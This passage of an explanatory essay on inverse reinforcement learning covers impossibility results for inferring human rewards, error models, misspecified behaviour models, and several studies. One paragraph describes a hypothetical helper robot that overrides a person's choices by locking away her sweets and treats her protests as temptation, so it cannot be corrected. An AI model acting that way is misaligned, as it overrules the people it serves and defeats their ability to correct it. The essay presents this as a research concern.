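The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can briefly express steps such as negation and "find the largest". Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is written as the single symbol 0, but they would have to know the true pair first.

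So far the degenerate pairs are only as simple as any other pair. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, and argue for but don't prove, that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than these. A reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to reproduce this effect and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair has to answer such questions, and the policy alone doesn't determine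 the answers.

If the conjecture is true, a prior that favors simplicity can strongly favor the wrong pair. Suppose the true pair takes 20 more bits to write down than a degenerate one. A prior that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit then makes the degenerate pair about a million times more probable than the true one, and no observation can change that ratio.

Other definitions of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but combining the indifferent pair in some states with the greedy pair in others could still divide the complexity between planner and reward in whatever proportion the rule requires.

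A more promising idea is to favour competent planners, which would achieve high rewards for many different reward functions. This rules out perversity and indifference. But the most competent planner is a perfectly rational one, and it also fits the woman's behaviour if she is rewarded for doing whatever she does. The prior therefore has to favour a level of competence below perfection, and the designer can't determine that level from her behaviour.

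### Why better prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (Arbital, 2015). He made the task as easy as he could by giving the learner unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The table would therefore include her answer to any question. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open, for the following reasons.

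1. In the long run, many important uses of AI require decisions better than those of the best available human experts.
2. A perfectly accurate model of a person tells a system what she would do. A system that acts on it will match her and do no better.
3. To do better, the system has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so that it can drop them and keep the rest. It gets this from the *error model*, the part of the behaviour model that describes how people fall short of what they want.
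4. People are not rational agents with some noise added. Their decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and describing how they depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing their behaviour completely.
5. The usual methods of machine learning can't find the error model, because they judge a model by how accurately it predicts. That standard gives no guidance about which part of a person's decisions is good and which is bad.

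This is why Christiano writes that "the error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." In the snack example, the noisy woman and the tempted woman have the same row in his table, and any way the robot might improve on her choices depends on which error model it uses.

The fifth step follows closely from Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem. The fourth is easier to dispute, because Christiano offers it as a judgement and a useful helper may not need a complete account of human error. A system that modelled only how people misread timetables and make arithmetic mistakes could improve some of their decisions, without any assumption about whether they should eat fewer sweets. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company, where it is much harder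 to say what a person without flaws would do. He also suspects that cognitive science will eventually show that this question was badly defined.

An error model also gives a helper grounds to overrule people. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is not fully rational, a helper that maximises her inferred reward function can gain by taking control of her behaviour. A robot that was sure the woman was merely tempted would have reason to lock the sweets away while she was asking for them. If the robot was wrong, her protests wouldn't correct it, because it would interpret them as more temptation.

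### Would the part labelled "utility function" contain human values?

In an online exchange, Jacob Cannell disagreed with Christiano about how hard the easy problem was. Cannell thought about a hundred lines of mathematics would be enough. In his proposal, the designer writes down a general model of a reinforcement learning agent, with one part for its knowledge of the world and another for its utility function (here, the same as a reward function). The learner then searches for the version of the model that best explains everything the person does. Cannell expected the learner to find an excellent explanation if it had perfect data and unlimited computing power. The designer could then take out the utility function and give it to a more capable agent.

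Christiano agreed that the result would predict people very well, but denied that the part labelled "utility function" would contain what they value. The search doesn't reward the model for using its parts as the designer labelled them, and the most efficient description of a human being probably isn't divided that way. For example, the utility function might use a complete model of the person, hidden elsewhere, to predict her next action and assign it a high value. This is the greedy pair again, and it fits her behaviour perfectly, whereas a utility function that contains what she values, paired with a perfectly rational planner, predicts none of her mistakes.

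When Cannell wrote out the equations, he saw that one part of the model could indeed take over the role of another. For example, the utility function could be constant, with all the information in the model of the world. He proposed to limit the model of the world to roughly the complexity of the human cortex and to train it first on scenes in which nobody acts. That would force it to learn about the world before the utility function was introduced. He also suggested a test with video games. A learner that watched expert players might infer that they wanted points and then beat them, which a system trained only to copy them would not do.

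Christiano thought the game experiment could probably do better than copying the players, but he doubted that existing methods would lead to perfect play. Games are a favourable case because the score is simple and the designer can favour simple rewards strongly enough to treat some of the players' moves as errors. Relying on this prior makes predictions of the players somewhat less accurate, which conflicts with the original plan to let the data decide everything.

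By the end, Cannell accepted that the method needs more prior structure than he first thought, and perhaps a reverse-engineered brain. He and Christiano still disagreed about whether the brain has the right structure. Cannell argued that neuroscience's most successful general theory describes the brain as a kind of reinforcement learner. Christiano would have been very surprised if any separate part of the brain implemented a utility function.

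That disagreement also bears on the objection that the simplicity results seem to prove too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, and that pair has degenerate versions too, such as laws that specify every event and no initial conditions. Yet physicists find the laws, and simplicity helps them do it. One reply is that the short laws are probably how the universe actually produces its history, so even a degenerate pair would have to contain them, thinly disguised. Similarly, if a reward function and a planner really produce human behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour should contain them, and someone who studied the program might recognise them. If the brain works in some other way, there may be no such pair to recognise, and in either case the negated pair would remain a candidate.

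### An attempt to learn the biases

In an introductory note to Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Shah asked whether machine learning could learn people's biases and rewards together. He summarized Armstrong's answer as "Not without more assumptions." Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried adding assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

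They simulated demonstrators on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. Six kinds of agent moved around the grids:

- an optimal agent
- a *naive* agent, which overvalues immediate rewards and doesn't foresee that it will give in to them
- a *sophisticated* agent, which has the same weakness but plans around it, for instance by taking a longer route to avoid a tempting small reward
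- a *myopic* agent, which plans only a few steps ahead
- an *overconfident* agent, which underestimates the chance that a move will go wrong
- an *underconfident* agent, which overestimates it.

Each also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann formula, which made twelve demonstrators in all.

The learner represented the planner as a neural network whose layers imitate *value iteration*, a standard algorithm that finds the best policy by repeatedly updating each square's value from the values of its neighbours. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The network is *differentiable*, which means the learner can calculate how a small change in the planner or the rewards would change the predicted behaviour, and adjust either to fit the demonstrations better.

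Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way on every grid. This does not exclude the negated pair, so they tried two ways to supplement the assumption. In the first, they gave the learner the true rewards on 7,000 grids. It trained the planner on those, then held the planner fixed and inferred the rewards on 1,000 more. In the second, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. The learner first trained the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 grids of biased behaviour.

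They scored each method by planning perfectly with its inferred rewards and measuring the true reward this earned as a percentage of the best possible. The table shows their average results for the six demonstrators without noise, the six with noise, and all twelve.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Neural planner, assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 75 | 85 | 80 |
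| Neural planner, learns biases from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Neural planner, learns biases starting from optimality | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Neural planner, learns biases with neither assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, assumes a nearly optimal demonstrator | 96 | 48 | 72 |

The version with neither assumption learned almost worthless rewards, as expected from the impossibility results, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from optimality. The exact planner predicted only 26%, though its inferred rewards achieved 98% of the possible score. Prediction is a rough measure here, because several moves are often equally good. Even so, the result clearly illustrates Christiano's fifth step, because someone who chose among these methods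 by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with almost worthless rewards.

With either assumption, learning the biases worked better on average than using the same neural planner with a fixed model. The gain was 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming Boltzmann rationality and about 20 over assuming optimality. Shah told Filan he was surprised that knowing some of the rewards helped only slightly more than assuming near-optimality.

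Shah and colleagues concluded that these gains were much smaller than the performance lost by using a neural network as the planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner scored 98%, while the learned ones scored 87% and 88%. The exact planner also did better than learning for every biased demonstrator without noise, even though its assumption about them was wrong. But learning did better for most noisy demonstrators, and the exact planner's score fell to 9% for both the plain Boltzmann agent and the noisy overconfident one. So the paper's conclusion holds for demonstrators who make the same mistakes every time, but not for most of those who also choose at random. Since people presumably do both, the results support learning biases more than the paper's summary suggests.

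How far this carries over to real people is unclear. The grids were simulated and the biases were simple. Shah told Filan that a method could score well mainly by finding the single best square, and the equivalent probably wouldn't be enough for human values. The known rewards are also hard to get outside a simulation. Filan mentioned a trick from economics of paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility. But this works only for people who are rational about lotteries, and we learn little from it about how much they value their health.

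### Assumptions that have to come from outside

Near-optimality and known rewards are both examples of what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which let a learner choose between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. No observation of behaviour can justify such an assumption, since both pairs predict the same behaviour. Formally, a normative assumption adjusts the joint prior over planners and rewards.

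Armstrong and Mindermann propose that the learner should treat shame and regret as evidence that a person has failed to get what he wanted. In their example, a contestant at a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot and looks at his feet. His behavior alone doesn't rule out that he wanted to misspell the word and then blush. With the proposed assumption, simplicity becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that shame means roughly the same thing on most occasions than to interpret each blush separately. If the woman at the office regularly regrets eating sweets, her regret supports the explanation that she gives in to temptation over the explanation that her choices are noisy.

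A few such assumptions might cover many cases, so nobody would have to label every blush by hand. But a system that treated shame as bad in itself might try to prevent people from feeling ashamed, which is easier than helping them to spell. People also feel ashamed of things they have no reason to regret. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. They infer that people must already share normative assumptions, and they hope that a learner could acquire the same ones.

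Recent methods still depend on such assumptions. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a demonstrator's intent by comparing the observed plan with other plans she could rationally have followed, so it assumes she is rational. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) assumes approximately optimal players, and even then cannot in general recover their complete rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not assume optimality and looks for a set of feasible reward functions.

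Another possibility is to examine the algorithm a person follows as well as her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls his bet, and she wants either to win the money or to flatter him by losing. The call fits both aims. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates the chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Someone who could read her algorithm could tell which aim she has, even though the action is the same.

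This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Whoever wrote the label in a program may be able to confirm this, but a researcher studying a brain would first have to find the quantity and then work out what it represents.

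## Which models of human behaviour are used, and what happens when they are wrong?

A record of behaviour doesn't show how a person's wants produced it, so a designer has to choose a behaviour model before learning starts. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) find that most IRL algorithms assume that people are optimal, that they are Boltzmann-rational, or that they follow the maximum causal entropy model. Skalse and Abate also expect every model of human behaviour to contain some error, except perhaps in narrow domains, so it is important to know which errors are harmless.

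### The three standard models

Suppose the commuter has given up the bus, and her new house has a front gate and a side gate. One cycle route starts at the front gate, and it is worth 7 to her. Two routes start at the side gate, and each is worth 6.9. She picks a gate, and if she has picked the side gate she then picks a route. (We can ignore discounting here.)

The *optimal* model predicts that she always leaves by the front gate. It has no noise parameter to set, and the rewards that fit a given policy are the solutions to a list of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. But the model rules out all mistakes. If she uses the side gate on some mornings, the model can fit her behaviour only if the routes are worth exactly the same to her.

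In the *Boltzmann* model, her choice depends on the best she can get through each gate, 7 against 6.9. With β = 1, she leaves by the front gate 52% of the time. One odd choice no longer rules out a reward function, and a small change in the rewards makes a small change in the predicted behaviour, so a learner can improve its estimate step by step. Mistakes still have to follow a pattern, with those that lose more reward being rarer. The formula also uses Q*, the value of an action if she makes no mistakes later, so it describes a person who expects to make no later mistakes even though she may make one at every step.

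In the *maximum causal entropy* model, the person's later randomness counts towards the value of what she does now. The probabilities of her actions must add up to 1, so the value of a state is

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

where the sum runs over the actions available in that state. If there is only one action, V is just the value of that action. If there are two equally good ones, V is higher than either by (log 2)/β, or about 0.69 when β is 1. The side gate is therefore worth 7.59, and she uses it 64% of the time, although the best route starts at the front.

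| Model (β = 1) | Leaves by the front gate | Leaves by the side gate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100% | 0% |
| Boltzmann | 52% | 48% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 36% | 64% |

The name comes from an equivalent description of the same person, in which she maximises her reward plus a bonus, weighted by α = 1/β, for the *entropy* (unpredictability) of her choices. The model is convenient because, in a world without chance events, the probability of a whole route depends only on its total reward. Here each of the three routes has a probability of about a third. Methods based on the model also scale better to large environments than Bayesian IRL does, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), though they usually return a single best reward function and no probabilities for the others.

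In their usual form, all three models assume that the person knows how the world works, discounts the future at a constant rate and has finished learning. The two noisy models also assume that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Real people break all these assumptions. Skalse and Abate cite work that found observable differences between human data and synthetic data generated from the standard assumptions.

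### What a learner can misread

Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner with a good model of how a person makes decisions can still be wrong about her actions, her information or her long-term plans.

Their example of a misread action is a video of two pilots, one of whom hits back by reflex when somebody attacks him. It isn't obvious whether the blow says anything about his values. Philosophers and neuroscientists might look at what went on in his mind beforehand. A learner that uses ready-made software to label the actions in the video takes over whatever answer the software's designers built in, and it never observes the mental process that could correct this. (A learner can also be wrong about which actions a person was able to take, which is a separate problem.)

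What a person knows matters just as much. In the café example, the man's colleague treated a walk to the closed café as strong evidence that he likes the walk, and lowered the probability that he wants coffee from 67% to about 10%. That is right only if the man knows the café has closed. If he hasn't heard, he is equally likely to set out whether he wants coffee or likes the walk, so the probability should stay at 67%. If there is an even chance that he has heard, it should fall only to about 51%. Steinhardt and Evans describe the same mistake. They also describe someone who keeps forgetting her passwords, and a learner that assumes perfect memory might conclude that she enjoys resetting them.

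As an example of a long-term plan, they imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a small flaw in its account of how the tasks lead to the goal can bring it below 99%, and then the wrong model looks better. The wrong model also predicts that she would carry on with the task if a shortcut to the goal appeared.

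A detailed enough record of behaviour could favour the right model, because a person working towards a goal does the boring task differently from a person who enjoys it. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but point to a precedent in language modelling. Models that predicted each word from the few preceding words did better than models built on grammatical trees, although linguistic theory gives sentences a tree structure. The trees helped mostly in rare sentences, and getting those right hardly changed the average score.

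The available data make long-term plans even harder to see. Websites hold short snapshots of many people, and the longer records cover only online activity. A record like this might show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam she passed or the internship she got as a result.

Even perfect prediction of a person's behaviour would not always settle what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of circumstances, yet most of us wouldn't want an assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. We rely on what we know about addiction, the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a learner needs.

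### Richer models of human error

A designer can build some of these mistakes into the behaviour model. Suppose the original commuter believes the bus is on time on 95% of mornings, when the true figure is 67%. Being on time is still worth 10 to her and cycling still costs her 2, so she thinks the bus is better by 1.55 and cycles on only 18% of mornings. A learner that is given the cost of cycling, but whose model assumes she knows the true figure, will estimate that being on time is worth just 1.5 to her.

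Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), developed a method for people with false beliefs of this kind. They assume that a person's actions are nearly optimal in the world as she imagines it. Their learner

1. watches her do several tasks for which it already knows the rewards;
2. searches for the beliefs about how the world works that would make her actions most probable under the maximum causal entropy model;
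3. keeps those beliefs fixed and infers her rewards in a new task.

If there is only one task in the first step, the learner can explain any behaviour by assuming the person believes every action leads straight to the goal. Using several tasks with different goals rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that she expects only outcomes that some real action could produce, which helped when her beliefs were not too far from the truth.

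In a simulated grid world, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the rewards of such misguided demonstrators, but it recovered accurate rewards once it used the beliefs from the second step. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method. They connect that result with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Their method avoids the difficulty because it starts from known rewards, as one version of Shah and colleagues' learner did.

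They also ran a study with 12 people, who played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. The learner inferred that the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant then used these inferred beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go, and chose the controls that would actually take the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that people hold false beliefs that a machine can find and use. The study doesn't test whether the method recovers what people want, since every player wanted to land between the flags.

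People can also be wrong about their own future behaviour. A *hyperbolic discounter* gives much less weight to a reward or cost one day away than to one today, but gives almost the same weight to one nine days away as to one ten days away. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work costs her 1, and if she finishes it she gets a reward of 10 on the day after the deadline. She divides every reward and cost by 1 plus the number of days until it comes. On each of the first eight days, working today costs her 1 and working tomorrow seems to cost only 0.5, so she puts it off. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer, and the reward is worth 5 to her, so she does the work.

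Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on a simulation much like this one. One assumed that Alice was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise, while the other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of delay, the learner that allowed only for noise was very confident that finishing the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished at the last moment, its estimate returned almost to its starting point, because its model could fit the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. The other learner never became confident that she didn't care. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had earlier studied such people in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), which Skalse and Abate count among the attempts to improve behaviour models by adding detail by hand.

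Another assumption, that a person's policy stays the same over time, fails whenever someone is new to a task. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) models a demonstrator who estimates how good each action is. She begins with no opinion, revises her estimates after every attempt, and chooses actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to her current estimates. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that uses this model can simulate her under each candidate reward function, update every simulation after each of her attempts, and check which one best predicts what she does next.

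A person's mistakes may also persist. If the commuter takes the bus on Monday out of habit, she will probably take it on Tuesday too. The standard noisy models treat each morning's choice as independent, which makes the learner overconfident. Earlier, three mornings of cycling raised the probability that cycling costs her only 2 from 50% to 95%, because each morning multiplied the odds by 2.7. If she instead chose once, with the same probabilities as on a single morning, and then stuck to that choice out of habit, the three mornings count as one choice, and the probability should rise only to 73%.

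Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, built this idea into a general model. They apply the exponential formula to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average. People with better policies are commoner, and each person keeps to her own policy, so watching her in one state can help to predict her in another. There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a long list of random numbers and returns the probability of each action. Each list of numbers stands for a different person. They train the network to produce policies that earn high rewards but differ from one another, and then use a person's actions to work out which of these policies she is likely to be following.

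They tested the policy model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recordings covered three kitchens and lasted about three minutes each. They call the comparison model Boltzmann rationality, but it is the maximum causal entropy model. It predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing, while the policy model did nearly as well as a system trained on recordings of other people playing in the same kitchens.

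Part of this gap came from players standing still, which accounted for most of the recorded actions. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those moments out, the maximum causal entropy model predicted better, but the other two were still ahead. The policy model's advantage therefore seems real but smaller than it looks when those moments are included.

Laidlaw and Dragan gave the policy model and the maximum causal entropy model the true reward for the game, so they tested prediction, not reward inference. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't lead a learner to the correct reward. This is plausible but too strong, because in Shah and colleagues' grid worlds the exact planner predicted an optimal agent's moves poorly but still inferred good rewards.

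### When mistakes help the learner

Human error can sometimes help IRL. According to Hong and colleagues, Chan, Critch and Dragan showed in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) that a learner that knows what type of irrationality a person has can infer her rewards better than if she acted optimally.

The commuter's false belief about the bus shows how this can happen. Suppose she always takes the option she thinks is better, and the learner knows that cycling costs her 2. If her beliefs are accurate and she cycles, the learner can conclude only that being on time is worth at least 6.7 to her. If she believes the bus is on time 95% of the time and still cycles, being on time must be worth at least 44. But the error doesn't always help. If she takes the bus with this false belief, the learner can conclude only that being on time is worth less than 44, whereas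 with accurate beliefs the same choice would show that it is worth less than 6.7.

Giles and Chan found something similar for people who are still learning. In their simplest example, a person has two actions, one of which usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana. If the outcomes are swapped half the time, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. A newcomer's first choice doesn't show this either, but the way her behaviour changes as she learns can. If she gets an apple and then repeats the action, she probably likes apples.

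The advantage also appeared in some larger simulations. In a grid world with very noisy demonstrators (β = 2), those who were still learning could reveal more about their rewards than those who had finished. With more reliable demonstrators (β = 10), those who had finished could reveal more. In small random environments, each attempt by a learning demonstrator revealed less, but a long series of attempts revealed more in total, because the demonstrator reacted to many different experiences over time. In all these comparisons, the algorithm inferring the rewards was given the correct type of demonstrator.

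### What the theorems say about a wrong model

Skalse and Abate asked what happens to a learner that has unlimited data but the wrong behaviour model. The person turns her reward function R into behaviour by a rule g, but the learner assumes a different rule f, so it settles on a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). They judge R′ by two standards. The weaker one requires R′ to have the same optimal policies as R. The stricter one requires R′ to rank all policies in the same order as R, which matters if the learner can't find an optimal policy. Skalse and Abate (2023) say in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that it can't in most complex environments.

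| Assumed model | When the optimal policies still come out right | When the ranking of all policies still comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Never, if the model is wrong | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | When the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | When only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | When only the weight on entropy is wrong |

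The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard however often and in whatever pattern a person makes mistakes, as long as the best action in each state is also the one she takes most often. The office worker who prefers sweets and takes them on 70% of days meets this condition. The tempted worker, who prefers fruit but also takes sweets on 70% of days, doesn't, and neither does the commuter who usually leaves by the side gate.

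The stricter standard is much harder to meet. Suppose the commuter pays close attention to her journey (β = 5) and little to her snacks (β = 0.5), and in each case the better option is worth 1 more to her. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both will infer gaps of 5 and 0.5. It identifies both of her favourites correctly but infers that the journey matters ten times as much as the snack. If it can help with only one, it has no good basis for choosing. Skalse later showed that the maximum causal entropy model tolerates an error in its weight, even if the error differs between reward functions. But the weight must be the same in every state.

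None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the environment responds to actions, even by the weaker standard. For example, a man chooses between a dessert now, worth 1 to him, and a better one tomorrow, worth 1.5. He halves tomorrow's rewards, so today's dessert seems better by 0.25. A learner that assumes he is a Boltzmann chooser with a discount factor of 0.9 would infer from this behaviour that tomorrow's dessert is worth 0.83. The learner would therefore take the dessert now, even though at its discount factor the true rewards favour waiting, since 0.9 × 1.5 is 1.35.

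Skalse and Abate found this surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. However, they use all-or-nothing standards and presume that a nearly correct discount factor gives nearly correct rewards. In their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they characterise exactly how behaviour may differ from the assumed model before the error in the reward passes a given threshold. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

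Hong and colleagues proved a pessimistic theorem and an optimistic one. They assume that the learner picks the reward parameters that make the demonstrations most probable, and that a correct model would identify the true parameters uniquely. They measure the model's error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as one approximates the other less well.

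The pessimistic theorem covers environments where actions vary continuously, as when turning a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward function, but whose rewards the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The demonstrations are exactly the actions this person is most likely to take, so the result doesn't depend on unlucky data.

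In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward is highest when she picks a number θ that the learner doesn't know. She follows the Boltzmann model with one exception. If θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval. If the interval is narrow enough, the exception hardly changes her overall behaviour. But if the interval is near 1 and she picks a number inside it, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model will conclude that θ is near 1, when the best explanation is that θ is near 0.

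Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because her quirk has to fall exactly on the actions in the data. Their optimistic theorem excludes her with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never lead her to pick vanilla. Under this condition,

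average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the model and the person

where c measures how sharply the probability of a choice falls away as the reward parameters move from their best-fitting values. So a better model gives a better guarantee. Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

The guarantee can be weak even where it holds. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1, c can be no larger than p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one option. The same c has to work for every reward function under consideration. If one of them would make the commuter cycle on 99.9% of mornings, c is at most 0.001 and the multiplier 2/c is at least about 2,000. A model that predicts 70% cycling when the truth is 73% has a divergence of only about 0.002, but the theorem still allows an error of about 2 in a gap whose true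 size is 1.

Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence itself grows at most in proportion to a person's false beliefs or to the error in her discount factor. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, who asked when the inferred reward has exactly the right optimal policies, because a reward can be close to the true one and still change which policy is best.

### What simulations and human data add

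The theorems allow both large and small errors but don't establish which are common. Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators in three grid worlds where the learner had to infer how much a distant goal was worth. A nearer square was worth 1, some squares were lava traps, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The demonstrators either underestimated this risk or gave too little weight to the future. As these biases grew, the error in the inferred reward increased gradually. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from players who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished training.

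Giles and Chan got a much worse result when their learner was wrong about whether the demonstrator was still learning. Their grid world had 25 possible reward functions, so the true one started with a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, a learner that assumed a demonstrator had finished learning when it hadn't gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%, averaged over 150 runs. A learner that made the opposite mistake did about as badly.

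A learner that modelled the demonstrator as still learning, but used the wrong model of how she credited actions with later rewards, usually did much better. In one case it reached at least 20% across most of the range of wrong settings. Including the right kind of error may therefore matter more than getting its details right. Giles and Chan also point out that the harm was greatest in the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

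Two differences between the studies probably explain much of the contrast. Hong and colleagues' partly trained players had stopped learning before they gave any demonstrations, so their behaviour was poor but consistent, whereas Giles and Chan's demonstrators changed as the learner watched. Giles and Chan also scored only the probability of the exact reward function, so a learner that was sure of a nearly correct one would score close to zero. Hong and colleagues measured distance from the true reward function, so the same learner would score well.

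Both sets of demonstrators were simulated, but Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from 10 people. The players tended not to account properly for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a system to imitate all 10 and treated its policy as the true human policy. They then gave the learner behaviour models that mixed this policy with a nearly optimal one in different proportions. The more weight a model gave to the human policy, the more accurately the learner inferred the landing pad's position.

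This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and each better model was made by mixing in more of the correct model, which a designer modelling real people doesn't have. Adding one true bias while leaving out another could move the inferred reward further from the truth, for instance if the errors from ignoring a person's impatience and her false beliefs had partly cancelled out.

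## Why do simple behaviour models lead the learner to copy people exactly?

In his exchange with Cannell, Christiano predicted that most, and perhaps all, of the behaviour models then in the literature would lead a learner to the *most-likely-action policy*, given unlimited data and a rich enough set of states. This policy takes the action the person takes most often in each state. Christiano offered no proof, and asked whether Cannell had a counterexample in mind.

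We can check the prediction with a short calculation for the three models that Skalse and Abate found to be the most common. The prediction holds exactly for the Boltzmann model. A learner that assumes one of the other two can choose an action other than the person's most likely one, but its choices still depend entirely on the record of what the person did.

### A reward function for every habit

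Suppose the commuter now cycles every day, and her route turns off a main road at a small sign. When it rains, her glasses get wet, so she misses the sign and has to double back. A navigation app has recorded all her rides and will soon start giving her directions.

Suppose also that she misses the turning every time it rains, and that the app assumes she acts optimally. One reward function that fits her behaviour gives 1 to whatever she does in each state and 0 to everything else. Her policy earns 1 at every step, which comes to a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. No policy can earn more than 1 at any step, so one that departs from hers loses something it can never make up. Her policy is therefore the only optimal one, missed turning included. (The greedy pair described by Mindermann and Armstrong used the same reward with a planner that looked only one step ahead, but a perfectly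 rational planner also fits.)

If she takes the turning on some wet mornings and misses it on others, the optimal model has to give the two choices equal value. A reward of 1 for every action she has ever taken in a state, and 0 for the rest, makes them equal. The app may then recommend either choice, but never an action she hasn't taken in that state.

The maximum causal entropy model can fit her varied behaviour exactly, frequencies included. If she takes every action at least occasionally, one reward function that does so is

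R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s)

This is the simplest case of the general formula that Cao and colleagues proved, with the value of every state set to 0. If every state is worth 0, the value of an action is its immediate reward, and the exponential of β times that reward is π(a|s). These probabilities add up to 1 in each state, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every state is indeed worth 0.

With β = 1, the office worker who takes sweets on 70% of days gets a reward of −0.36 for sweets and −1.20 for fruit. The gap is the same 0.85 as before. An action that someone always takes has a reward of 0, and rarer actions have lower rewards.

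If the commuter misses the turning on 95% of wet mornings, the app assigns a value of −0.05 to missing it and −3.00 to taking it. It therefore records her mistake as a strong preference. The gap of 2.94 is almost three times the gap between the bicycle and the bus when she still used both. The more often she makes the mistake, the stronger the preference appears. The gap would be 0.41 if she missed the turning on 60% of wet mornings and 4.6 if she missed it on 99%.

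The check did not depend on how the world responds to her actions, so this reward function produces the same policy in every environment with the same states and actions. Under it, the commuter would still cycle on 73% of mornings after the bus lane opened. A learner that inferred this reward function would lose the advantage IRL was supposed to have over copying.

For the Boltzmann model, a small change to the formula is enough:

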